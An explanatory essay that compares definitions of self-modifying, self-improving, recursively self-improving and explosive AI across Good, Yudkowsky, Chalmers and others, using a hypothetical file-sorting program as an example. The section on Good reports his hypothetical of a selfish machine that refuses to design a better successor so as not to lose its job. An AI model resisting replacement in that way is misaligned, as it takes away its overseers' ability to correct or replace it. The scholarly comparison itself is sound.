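# Self-modifying, self-improving, recursively self-improving, explosive: the definitions of Good, Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Yampolskiy compared

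## What is the difference between changing, improving and improving at improving?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an artificial intelligence could improve its own design, then use the added capability to improve it again. People have written about versions of this idea for at least sixty years, and have often confused it with three related ones: software that merely changes itself, software that improves itself, and improvement that keeps accelerating until the software far exceeds human abilities. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that "self-improvement" was still used for a model that revises its own draft, a program that rewrites its own code, and a system that does AI research by itself.

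Much of the later argument goes back to four authors. The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "ultraintelligent machine" for one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected such machines to design all the machines that came after, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described seed AI in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Later writers often cite this text as Yudkowsky (2007), after the year it appeared in a book. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers recast Good's reasoning as an argument with numbered premises, so that a critic could see which one to deny.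 The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), classified self-improving software by how deep its changes go, and required the recursive kind to get "better at getting better".

### A program that sorts files

A hypothetical program that sorts the files on a company's server into folders can illustrate the difference between these terms. It sorts 10,000 files a minute, and every night it is allowed to spend one hour working on itself.

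A system modifies itself when it changes its own code, parameters or instructions, whatever the effect on its performance. For example, a program that sorts files into folders could rename its own variables and still put the same files into the same folders at the same speed.

On Tuesday the program tries different values for one setting, the number of files it loads into memory at once, and keeps the best one. It now sorts 12,000 files a minute, 20% more than before, and it still does so a week later. This is self-improvement, in which a system's own activity raises its performance on a stated measure and the gain lasts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates "local improvement", which disappears at the end of an episode, from updates that a system carries into later ones. If the program had sorted one batch with the better value and then discarded the value,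 that batch would have gone faster but the program would not have improved.

On Wednesday it rewrites the routine that searches for better settings. The old routine tried values at random, whereas the new one uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next. This doesn't make files move any faster that night. But on Thursday the new routine finds, within its hour, a combination of settings that raises the speed by another 15%, to 13,800 files a minute, where the old routine would have found one worth 5%. Together, the two nights amount to recursive self-improvement, which is self-improvement that also raises the system's capacity to make further improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction, based on whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. Wednesday's new search routine meets that criterion, but Tuesday's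 new setting doesn't.

Now suppose that each rewrite helps the next one achieve a larger gain in less time. The first gain, of 10%, takes eight days, the next, of 20%, takes four, and the third, of 40%, takes two. After a fortnight the program sorts about 25,500 files a minute. This is explosive self-improvement, meaning recursive self-improvement whose growth meets a stated condition of speed or acceleration. Authors state different conditions. *Against the singularity hypothesis* sets three: a named quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. A file sorter could meet the first two for a fortnight, until it reached the disk's maximum speed, without causing a discontinuity in human history.

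### A means and a result

Explosive self-improvement is a kind of recursive self-improvement, which is in turn a kind of self-improvement. Self-modification is not part of this hierarchy, because it is a means, something a system does to itself, while self-improvement is a result, and either can occur without the other.

A program can change itself without improving. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code to evade detection software but keep the same underlying algorithm. Yampolskiy uses "self-modification" only for changes like these, which bring no improvement. The wider sense used for the file sorter also includes changes that help and changes that do harm, such as a new setting that makes the program crash on large folders.

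In the opposite case, the file sorter leaves its code, settings and instructions alone and writes a catalogue of every file it has already seen. The next night it looks up old files instead of opening them, and finishes earlier. Its own activity has produced a lasting improvement without changing the program. Some definitions of self-improvement would exclude this. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, defines self-improving as a process in which an agent changes itself to reach its goal better, so the definition specifies the means as well as the result. He remarks that writers usually leave the mere acquisition of knowledge out of the definition of self-improving AI. He also concedes that neural networks leave little distinction between the two, because a network stores what it learns in the same numerical parameters that determine how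 it behaves, so learning changes the program.

We can't infer from a log full of self-edits that a system improved, or from a better score that it edited itself.

### What a definition has to fix

Whether Tuesday's gain counts as self-improvement depends on five choices that the plain words leave open: the boundary of the system, the improver, the measure of performance, the budget, and what counts as one generation.

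Whether a program has modified itself depends on where the boundary of the program is drawn. A program tuned by a search routine has tuned itself if the routine is part of the program, but if the routine is a separate tool on another machine, the same event is ordinary maintenance. This question often comes up with today's AI agents, because an agent consists of a language model plus a harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model). An agent that rewrites its harness has changed itself if the harness lies inside the boundary, even though the model is unchanged. The boundary can also include people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) allows recursive improvement to run through a whole research arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computers, provided that whoever makes the claim specifies how much the humans do and where.

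The improver is the part of a system, or the separate system, that finds and makes the changes. Yudkowsky divides any process of improvement into an improver and a "content base", the material it works on. In his account of human culture, the brain was the improver and hardly changed, while the stock of knowledge grew and made further knowledge easier to get. An optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code, makes thousands of improvements, but he doesn't call any of them self-improvements. On Tuesday the file sorter's search routine was the improver and the settings were the content base. On Wednesday the search routine became content, so some other part of the program must have rewritten it, and that part may well have stayed fixed. Similarly, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that edits its own code and archives the resulting variants, the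 edited agent takes part in the next round of editing, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* cautions that such systems may still rely on a fixed procedure for producing and judging the edits.

"Better" means nothing without a measure. Chen and colleagues therefore define improvement relative to an evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. For software with one job, Yampolskiy lists measures such as less time, less memory, fewer errors or a closer approximation to the best answer. For general-purpose software, he notes that a gain in one domain may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is an improvement. The choice of measure can also determine whether a change counts as an improvement at all. Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as independent, so a system that becomes faster without changing in any other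 relevant way, like the file sorter on Tuesday, has not become more intelligent.

Even an agreed measure can take a lot of testing to apply. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm that a new version of a chess program is 1% better than the old one, for example with 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses. The estimate looks low. If the two versions were equally strong and no game ended in a draw, the new version would still win 5,050 games or more about one time in six by luck. At that win rate, it would take about 40,000 games for the result to be two standard deviations above an even score.

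The budget covers the time, computation and money the system may use. With a second processor, the file sorter would sort more files, but it would have learned nothing about improving itself. Yampolskiy argues that buying more memory does not count toward recursive improvement, whereas engineering a faster type of memory would. Turchin, whose definition is broader, calls getting more or better hardware the simplest way for an AI to self-improve. The task and the search each need a fixed budget. If Thursday's search had run for ten hours instead of one, we could have concluded little about the new routine from the 15% gain.

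A generation is one completed cycle in which a system produces its changed self or its successor. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a cycle in which the system takes part in modifying itself, the modifications stay, and the revised system does the next round of work and improvement. Suppose the file sorter tests 200 values in a night and keeps one. By this description, that is one generation and 199 discarded trials. Chalmers's definition is stricter. He numbers his systems AI<sub>0</sub>, AI<sub>1</sub>, AI<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a system gets the next number only if the previous one created it and it exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least a fixed amount, δ. Any claim that improvements are arriving sooner depends on how generations are counted.

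### Changing oneself or building a successor

The "self" in all these terms is ambiguous. A system can alter itself, or it can build another system that continues the work. Good meant the second, since his machines design other machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* reads him as describing a feedback process in technological development that doesn't require any single program to rewrite its own code. Chalmers allows both, describing a system able "to improve itself or to design further systems".

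Yampolskiy noticed that self-modification tends to turn into building a different system. He asks what "self" has improved if each generation replaces most of the source code. He suggests reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement" instead, so that the system is trying to create a different system that achieves the same goals better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, explaining in a footnote that the process applies to itself and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. The distinction also blurs for a practical reason. Turchin points out that a program that rewrites its own core while running may crash, so it needs a fresh copy to work on, and there are then two programs, a parent and a child.

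Suppose the file sorter writes a new sorter in another programming language, tests it, switches it on and deletes itself. The definitions given above count the new sorter as a successor, one generation on, whereas a definition that required change in place would say that one program ended and another began. But the new sorter counts as a successor only if the old program did the work of producing it, and that condition is hard to apply to AI laboratories, where people and models share the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, while people kept the advantage in choosing which problems matter. Whether Claude was then building its successor or helping people to build it depends on where one draws the boundary.

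Building a successor makes it easier to compare versions, because the parent can go on existing and an observer can run the two side by side. Changing a system in place destroys the earlier version unless somebody has kept a copy.

### What separates the terms, and who could check

Each of the four terms therefore raises the questions of what separates it from the next and whether anyone could check that it applies. For the file sorter, comparing Monday's code with Sunday's establishes self-modification, and timing the program on the same files and the same machine establishes self-improvement. Recursion is harder to establish. Thursday's 15% does not prove it, because the old routine might have found the same settings, and the only way to find out is to test both routines. Establishing an explosion would require a dated series of generations.

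Eric Baum, author of *What is Thought?*, told Yudkowsky on a mailing list in 2006 that he saw no real distinction between improving and improving at improving. He argued that a system could keep a simple, fixed top level that only picks whatever works, and become just as intelligent by improving the parts underneath. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, argued that a mind can apply all its intelligence to improving itself, whichever level contributes most, and that it matters how deeply the mind can change itself. Humans have passed on better and better methods of thinking, but nobody can speed up their neurons from 200 to 200 million cycles a second by thinking.

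Even people who agree that the line exists disagree about where it is. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws it where the mechanism of improvement itself improves, and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached that point. Anthropic also writes that "we are not there yet", but by that it means an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The file sorter met the paper's standard on Wednesday night, but it will never meet Anthropic's.

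## What did Good mean by an ultraintelligent machine and an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good published his best-known argument in 1965, but he had been returning to it for fourteen years. Where he introduces the intelligence explosion, he cites three of his earlier texts: a book review of 1951, a lecture that IBM printed in 1959 and an essay of 1962. The texts differ on which machine starts the process and what then explodes.

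### From programming to designing

Good (1951), reviewing D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming". This is the closest he came to the modern idea of self-improving software, since the machine works on its own program. In his later texts he wrote about the design of machines instead.

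*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, is mostly about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart. On the last page, Good predicts that once somebody has designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will "clearly" occur. He expects that machines will then take over all the problems of science and technology, and that people will no longer need to work. He doesn't explain how capable the first machine must be to count as "good enough".

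Good expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would not be much use until it was near a "critical size", so there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Eight pages earlier, Good had defined something much closer to getting better at getting better. By his definition, an organization with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method it uses to make those changes is also a procedure, which he called a procedure of type II. Improving that method is learning of type II, "and so on". When the file sorter from the previous section found a better setting on Tuesday, it learned. When it replaced its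 search routine on Wednesday, that was learning of type II, provided that its experience with the old routine guided the change. But Good used the idea only for a conjecture about the layers of the brain's cortex, and didn't mention it when he discussed the explosion.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes the steps leading up to the explosion. Good says the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton or better for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, explain how it was built, and have it design a bigger and much more economical one. The machine therefore has to learn how it works, but it applies that knowledge to a different machine.

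At this stage Good predicts an "explosive development in science", and an endnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This condition is weaker than the later phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests, because it concerns the progress of science rather than the intelligence of machines, and it requires high speed but not the acceleration that some later authors require. If no science had ever produced more than 100 important discoveries a year, and a group of machines then made 1,000 a year, that development would be explosive in Good's sense even if the rate stayed constant and the machines never designed a better machine.

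### The argument of 1965

In the 1965 paper, the explosion becomes one of intelligence, and an ultraintelligent machine sets it off. Good defines this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of these activities, so he infers that it could design "even better machines". There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

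Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine specifies how capable the machine must be relative to the cleverest human, but not how it reaches that level or whether it ever changes. A machine that people built by hand and that never altered its own code could therefore qualify, while a file sorter that rewrote itself every night for years could still fall far short.

Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. The machine must outdo people in every intellectual activity, but only machine design matters to the next step. A machine that designed better machines than any engineer could, but wrote poor poetry, would not be ultraintelligent, though it could still start the same chain of designs.

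Good says that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines", but he doesn't specify what they are better than. His definition implies only that the machine can design better machines than people can. An explosion requires it to design a machine better than itself, which it might be unable to do even if it were a better designer than any human. When Good says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he is assuming, without stating it, that each machine can design one better than itself. J. S. Hall makes a related point in an analysis of self-improving AI. If humans can, given enough time, create an AI that is their equal, that AI could create another of the same level, but it doesn't follow that either the humans or the AI could go on improving without limit.

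Chalmers repairs the first step by adding the premise that humans designed the first machine. A machine better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can't be more intelligent than the best that humans can design, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.

Without the added fact, the argument does not establish that the first ultraintelligent machine can design a machine better than itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best machine people could ever design scores 100 on a scale of intelligence. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it scores at most 100. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can produce a machine that scores above 100, say 110, which is more intelligent than itself. If the first machine had instead scored 150 and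 had not come from human designers, the argument would still guarantee only a successor above 100, and a successor scoring 110 would be much less intelligent than the first machine.

It is less clear whether people "design" a machine that they train. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which people would teach with rewards and punishments, much as they teach a child. Its builders might not understand in detail how it handled meaning. Chalmers' repair still works if "design" covers every way people can produce a machine, including training. But then the machine has to be better than people at the whole job of producing machines, which is harder than being better at drawing up plans.

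Even with the repair, the argument gets only as far as the second machine. No human designed that machine, so being a better designer than humans doesn't show that it can design something better than itself. Chalmers continues "by similar reasoning" that the second machine is more intelligent than the first, so it should also be the better designer. This is a further assumption, because Good's definition compares machines only with people. Chalmers later turns it into a formal induction.

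A machine that can design a better machine also might not do so. Chalmers adds a condition that Good left out, expecting a sequence of ever more intelligent machines "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". Even an endless sequence need not be an explosion. If the machines scored 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last, every machine would surpass its designer but none would reach 120.

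Good gave a reason to think that the distance between an ordinary human mind and an ultraintelligent machine is short. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. He made a similar guess in his 1962 essay, that a baby Newton costs only slightly more than an ordinary baby.

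### A machine that refuses to be replaced

Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine able to design a much better one might not wish to replace itself. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". He returned to the problem in 1965, mentioning a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment".

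In Good's account of the explosion, self-improvement is a fallback for when the machine won't build a successor. Both of his examples add hardware, which Turchin counts as self-improvement, but they look like the memory purchases that Yampolskiy excludes from recursive self-improvement. A larger machine might become a better designer, or it might only do the same work faster.

In another endnote, Good suggests that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might have insuperable problems of organization and become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can be too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent, but he prefers other explanations. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a bigger head might make a person top-heavy. These limits may not apply to a machine, which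 can fill a building and need not be made of neurons.

Good may not have thought the difference between enlarging oneself and building a successor was important. He expected the machines to communicate so as to act as one, and remarked that if the links between them were close enough, whether they counted as one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". If an old machine designed a new one and then connected itself to it, the old machine could equally well be described as having grown.

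### How sure Good was

Good applied "unquestionably" to what would happen once the machine existed, and was much less certain that anyone would build it. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and similar work. These machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope for an explosive development would then be specially bred men and women, who might find a way past the ceiling. But he thought it "odds on", or more likely than not, that there was no ceiling.

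Good considered a ceiling on machine intelligence below the level of gifted humans, which would prevent the explosion from starting. He didn't discuss a higher ceiling that would stop the explosion after it had started. An editor of the volume came closer to this in a note after the passage, warning that some scientific problems, such as psychical research, may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. If such problems are common, machines could keep getting more intelligent without producing the explosive development in science that Good predicted.

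Good's predicted dates also changed. In the lecture of December 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if people managed to develop one in the next hundred years at all. That means between 1972 and 1988, with 1978 as the central guess. In the 1962 essay he gave 1978 again, this time as the year when "all this will come to pass", including the explosion. By 1965 he claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. Nobody built one in that time, which counts against his forecast but not against his argument about what would follow if somebody did.

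He was also unsure that the outcome would be good. In the lecture that preceded his 1965 paper, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway" but complained that he didn't pursue its most disturbing consequences. That is a fair description of the passage Vinge quotes from the 1965 paper, but not of the lecture.

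### Von Neumann's critical size and Minsky's self-improving programs

Nine years before Good's IBM lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann had used the same phrase, "critical size", in lectures at the University of Illinois. He was trying to reconcile the fact that living things have had descendants far more elaborate than themselves with an argument that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general an automaton that builds another seems to need a complete description of the new one as well as rules for building it.

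Von Neumann answered that both observations are right, but on different sides of a threshold of complication. Below the critical size, automata can build only simpler automata, and the process is "degenerative". Above it, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", because each automaton can produce others that are more complex and more capable than itself. By "complication" he meant how difficult and involved an automaton's operations can be, rather than how intricate the automaton is. He admitted that he couldn't yet measure this, but thought the threshold would be in the millions if one simply counted parts.

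lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, judges that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He did address the question that Good passed over, whether a maker can produce something that surpasses it. His answer depends on the complexity of the maker and doesn't mention human ability, so the threshold could lie far below human intelligence or far above it. He was also more cautious than Good, since he claimed only that the process can become explosive.

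But von Neumann was writing about evolution, not intelligent designers. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that he was looking for the minimum complexity that evolution by natural selection requires. He pointed out that copying alone is trivial, because crystals do it without becoming more complex. An automaton above his threshold therefore does not need to understand anything about how it is built. Its offspring could vary by accident, and the more capable ones could survive.

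A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, expresses part of the idea mathematically. It assigns each entity a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls from parent to offspring and never recovers. It also proves that a threshold exists, but the rank concerns the ability to reproduce, so the result doesn't show that machines above the threshold would become more intelligent.

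Good may have taken the phrase "critical size" from von Neumann, but in the lecture he cites von Neumann only on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Von Neumann's better-known remark about an approaching "singularity" in history is a separate idea. Vinge, who quotes it from the mathematician Stan Ulam, thinks it referred to the normal acceleration of technology, not to machines more intelligent than people.

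The year after Good's paper appeared, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a different starting point. *Scientific American's A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage in which he argues that a program can't improve itself substantially without at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognize improvements. Given a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. He wrote that the programs of 1966 couldn't do this and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. That puts them in much the same position as automata below von Neumann's critical size. Minsky wrote that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement".

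Minsky's condition is closer to Good's 1951 sentence than to his 1965 definition, because it concerns what a program can do to itself. A program might meet the condition while people still surpassed it at almost everything else. Good had also seen that recognizing an improvement was a separate problem. In the IBM lecture, he asked how an automaton could tell that it had found a better way to classify its experiences, and suggested that it could then reward itself by reinforcing whatever procedure had worked.

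But Minsky gave no test for a "genuine" capacity. The file sorter could detect an improvement by counting the files it sorted per minute, and it had enough information about its own search routine to write a better one. It would still stop improving once it reached the disk's maximum speed.

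## What is a seed AI, and what must it be able to do?

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Minsky had earlier imagined a program that could treat its own improvement as another problem to solve. A generation later, Yudkowsky made such a program the goal of a research plan and called it a seed AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described it as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself to become more intelligent, and then to do so again with the added intelligence. Yudkowsky set out the theory in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and used it as the background for *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a proposal for making such systems benevolent.

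### Three abilities

Yudkowsky uses "self-understanding" to mean a working model of how one's own thinking produces its results. He imagines an AI called Aisa that notices which rules of thumb it uses, and when. It uses these observations to predict which rule it will use next and how well the rule will work. It then acts on its predictions, for example by giving more computing power to a process that tends to produce useful thoughts.

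An AI can also understand its own code to different degrees. With little understanding, it can rewrite code only in ways that leave the algorithm unchanged, as a compiler does. If it knows what the code is for, it can see that two different ways of storing a list do the same job. If it can also link a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to the algorithm responsible, it can invent and test replacements. The file sorter would need this level of understanding to rewrite its search routine deliberately rather than by luck. At the top of Yudkowsky's scale, the AI has a concept of intelligence and can trace it through its own thinking down to specific source code and stored data. He warns that even this doesn't guarantee progress, because the AI's inventions may be worse than what its programmers already have.

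Self-modification is the ability that people most obviously lack. They can reflect on their thoughts but not on their individual neurons, whereas a program can have full access to its own code. Yudkowsky suggests that programmers could also give an AI a sense for code, comparable to human vision. He compares a human programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time. An AI with this sense might write better programs than people do even while its general intelligence was below theirs. At first, it would understand only small parts of itself, and its programmers would have to tell it what counted as improving those parts.

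The recursion starts when the AI becomes partly responsible for its own components. Once it has improved a component, anything that makes it more intelligent gives it a chance to improve that component again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has improved two of its 100 components. If its programmers then make it more intelligent, it may find better versions of those two, but this will add little compared with the programmers' own work. If it had improved 80, the same upgrade could lead to changes throughout the system. Yudkowsky adds that one follow-up round of improvements doesn't necessarily make another possible.

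### How a seed AI differs from Good's machine

Yudkowsky defines a seed AI by its design, particularly the loop it is supposed to produce, whereas Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by how its abilities compare with people's.

The words "designed for" refer to the builders' purpose. Read literally, they cover a system built for recursive self-improvement even if it never achieves any. They leave out a system that acquired the ability by accident, such as a language model trained only to predict text, even if it went on to redesign itself well. Yudkowsky also calls a seed AI a "strongly self-improving process", which implies that the recursive improvement actually happens. Confirming this would require a record of improvements, since design documents could show only what the builders intended.

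Good's machine surpasses the cleverest human from the start, whereas a seed AI may begin far below an ordinary human, with its programmers doing most of the improving. Yudkowsky describes how the AI could take on more of this work. At first, a programmer working with the AI gets no more done than a programmer with an ordinary compiler. Later the AI improves a few of its components, but too little to speed up the project. Then it does a significant portion of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. Anthropic's account of Claude writing most of the company's code while people choose the problems resembles this stage. After that, the AI makes the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time.

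Good and Yudkowsky also differ on what improves. In Good's main argument, a machine designs another machine, and it enlarges itself only if it refuses to be replaced. Yudkowsky's seed AI works on the architecture that produces its own intelligence. He didn't think self-improvement was a shortcut to building AI, because a seed AI's parts can be primitive but must work together as a complete mind before it has any intelligence to apply to them.

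### Turing's child machine

The idea of starting with a simple mind goes back at least to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, quotes Turing's estimate that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, Turing thought, about sixty people might write an intelligent program in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed programming an imitation of a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

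Hall calculates that this would take less than 1% of the effort. Sixty people working for fifty years put in 3,000 person-years, while bringing up a child takes part of one adult's time for twenty years. Even full-time teaching would take only 20 person-years, or 0.7% of the total. The figure leaves out the work of programming the child, which Turing hoped would be easy.

Like a seed AI, the child machine starts well below adult intelligence, and its builders write only a small part of what it will eventually know. But education fills the blank sheets without changing the mechanism. Suppose a teacher shows the file sorter 1,000 correctly filed contracts, and it learns to file them. If it then needs another 1,000 examples to learn to file invoices, it has become better at filing but no better at learning. The teacher also did much of the work, so the system didn't improve through its own activity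 alone.

Education can also include lessons in how to study. These make later lessons easier and so raise the pupil's capacity to improve, but the pupil still learns everything through the same mechanism. The child machine would become a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense if its builders designed it to learn programming and then revise that mechanism. Turing's proposal, as Hall presents it, doesn't include this step.

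### Why Yudkowsky thinks humans improve only weakly

Yudkowsky thinks humanity is in much the same position as the educated child machine. He calls a process weakly self-improving if a roughly constant improver works on material whose parts reinforce one another. His main example is human culture, where the brain is the constant improver. Evolution is another, since it produced ever more complex animals without becoming more intelligent itself. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements directly increase the improver's intelligence.

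Yudkowsky thought a seed AI's progress could be slower than exponential at first, because its improver starts out much weaker than a human brain. Later progress could be faster than exponential, because the improver would itself be improving. He therefore didn't conclude from the exponential growth of human knowledge that a seed AI must also improve exponentially.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar distinction in an email exchange with Yudkowsky in February 2002. He wrote that when humans modify themselves, their low-level learning algorithms and ways of representing knowledge stay fixed.

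Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that inventions such as writing, mathematics and the experimental method had shaped history but had a "comparatively shallow" effect on the brain. His argument, made in blog posts that form part of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), answers the objection that these tools changed the improver, since people who have them make discoveries that their ancestors couldn't. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, couldn't rewrite his own brain to follow it. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve nothing. No training in rationality can turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein.

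These examples show that science depends on the brain, but not that science adds little to it. A chimpanzee can't use the experimental method, but a human without it also discovers much less than a human who has it. Whether the improver has changed depends partly on what counts as part of it. The brain has stayed almost constant since before the invention of farming, but a research institute with its libraries, instruments and methods has changed enormously, and each change has made others easier.

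A fixed brain removes one source of acceleration in discovery, but it doesn't rule out getting better at getting better. Suppose the rate of discovery equals the quality of the brain multiplied by the quality of its methods, and both start at 1. If the methods double in quality every century and the brain never changes, the rate after three centuries is 8. If the brain also doubles in quality every century, the rate is 64. Discovery accelerates in both cases. How much a fixed brain matters depends on how easy it would be to improve the brain's design, which the example assumes.

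### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, understood Yudkowsky to mean that changes to the improver matter more than other innovations, and asked whether history supported this. If the view was right, Hanson argued, natural selection and human culture should have brought the greatest accelerations, followed by cells, sex, writing and science. He listed five main events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. He thought that perhaps two of them fitted the second group and none fitted the first, but admitted that the fossil record was too poor to expect a close match.

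Hanson had better data on humans. The arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, and he didn't think new ways of thinking had caused farming or industry. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. He thought farming began when people had accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful by itself. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

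Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his posts, from which he had never tried to derive such predictions. He also questioned the measure. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy, a fixed supply of rabbits may support fewer wolves, so counting wolves would make the improved design look worse. He thought farming had affected human thought indirectly, by feeding more people and producing a surplus that eventually supported cities, specialists and writing.

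Hanson asked why a future change to the improver should cause an acceleration if such changes hadn't caused past accelerations. Yudkowsky's reply makes his view harder to refute with historical evidence, but it also leaves the view with less historical support. He had himself called his comparison with the history of life "mere analogic reasoning". His remaining argument is about mechanism, that a system able to redesign whatever does its thinking has an option that no earlier improver had. Hanson answered that the ability to make such changes doesn't bring the wisdom to make useful ones.

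Hanson also gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools for thinking, which would then help them build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He thought that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

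Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and the first humans partly to "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A better computer mouse doesn't make its inventor much better at inventing. But Engelbart's team was small and also had no way to improve its members' brains. Either limit could explain its result, so the case can't show whether an AI that could redesign itself would still need thousands of insights from outside.

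### How capable must a seed be?

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI's access to its own design isn't enough. Yudkowsky wrote in the debate that a weak AI would do nothing with that access, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. There must then be some level of ability at which self-improvement starts to sustain itself. Yudkowsky's 2002 text calls this the point of open-ended self-improvement. Beyond it, an AI that has made every improvement it can find has become intelligent enough to find new ones, and no longer needs its programmers. Below it, the improvements run out, as the file sorter's would once its search routine could find no better settings or code. A program might also keep improving by searching harder, but it would need several times more computing power for each equal step than for the last.

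Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea" where this point lies. He thought it could be below human-level general intelligence, since an AI with a sense for code, great speed and no boredom might put far more effort into its own design than a human programmer could. Evolution, which has no general intelligence itself, had also produced it. But he advised developers to aim for general intelligence first, because a weak AI would understand too little of itself.

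He also argued that an AI equal to a human should be able to improve its own code, since humans would already have solved the programming problems involved in building it. But a team would probably have solved them over many years, and an AI that matches one person has not yet matched the team.

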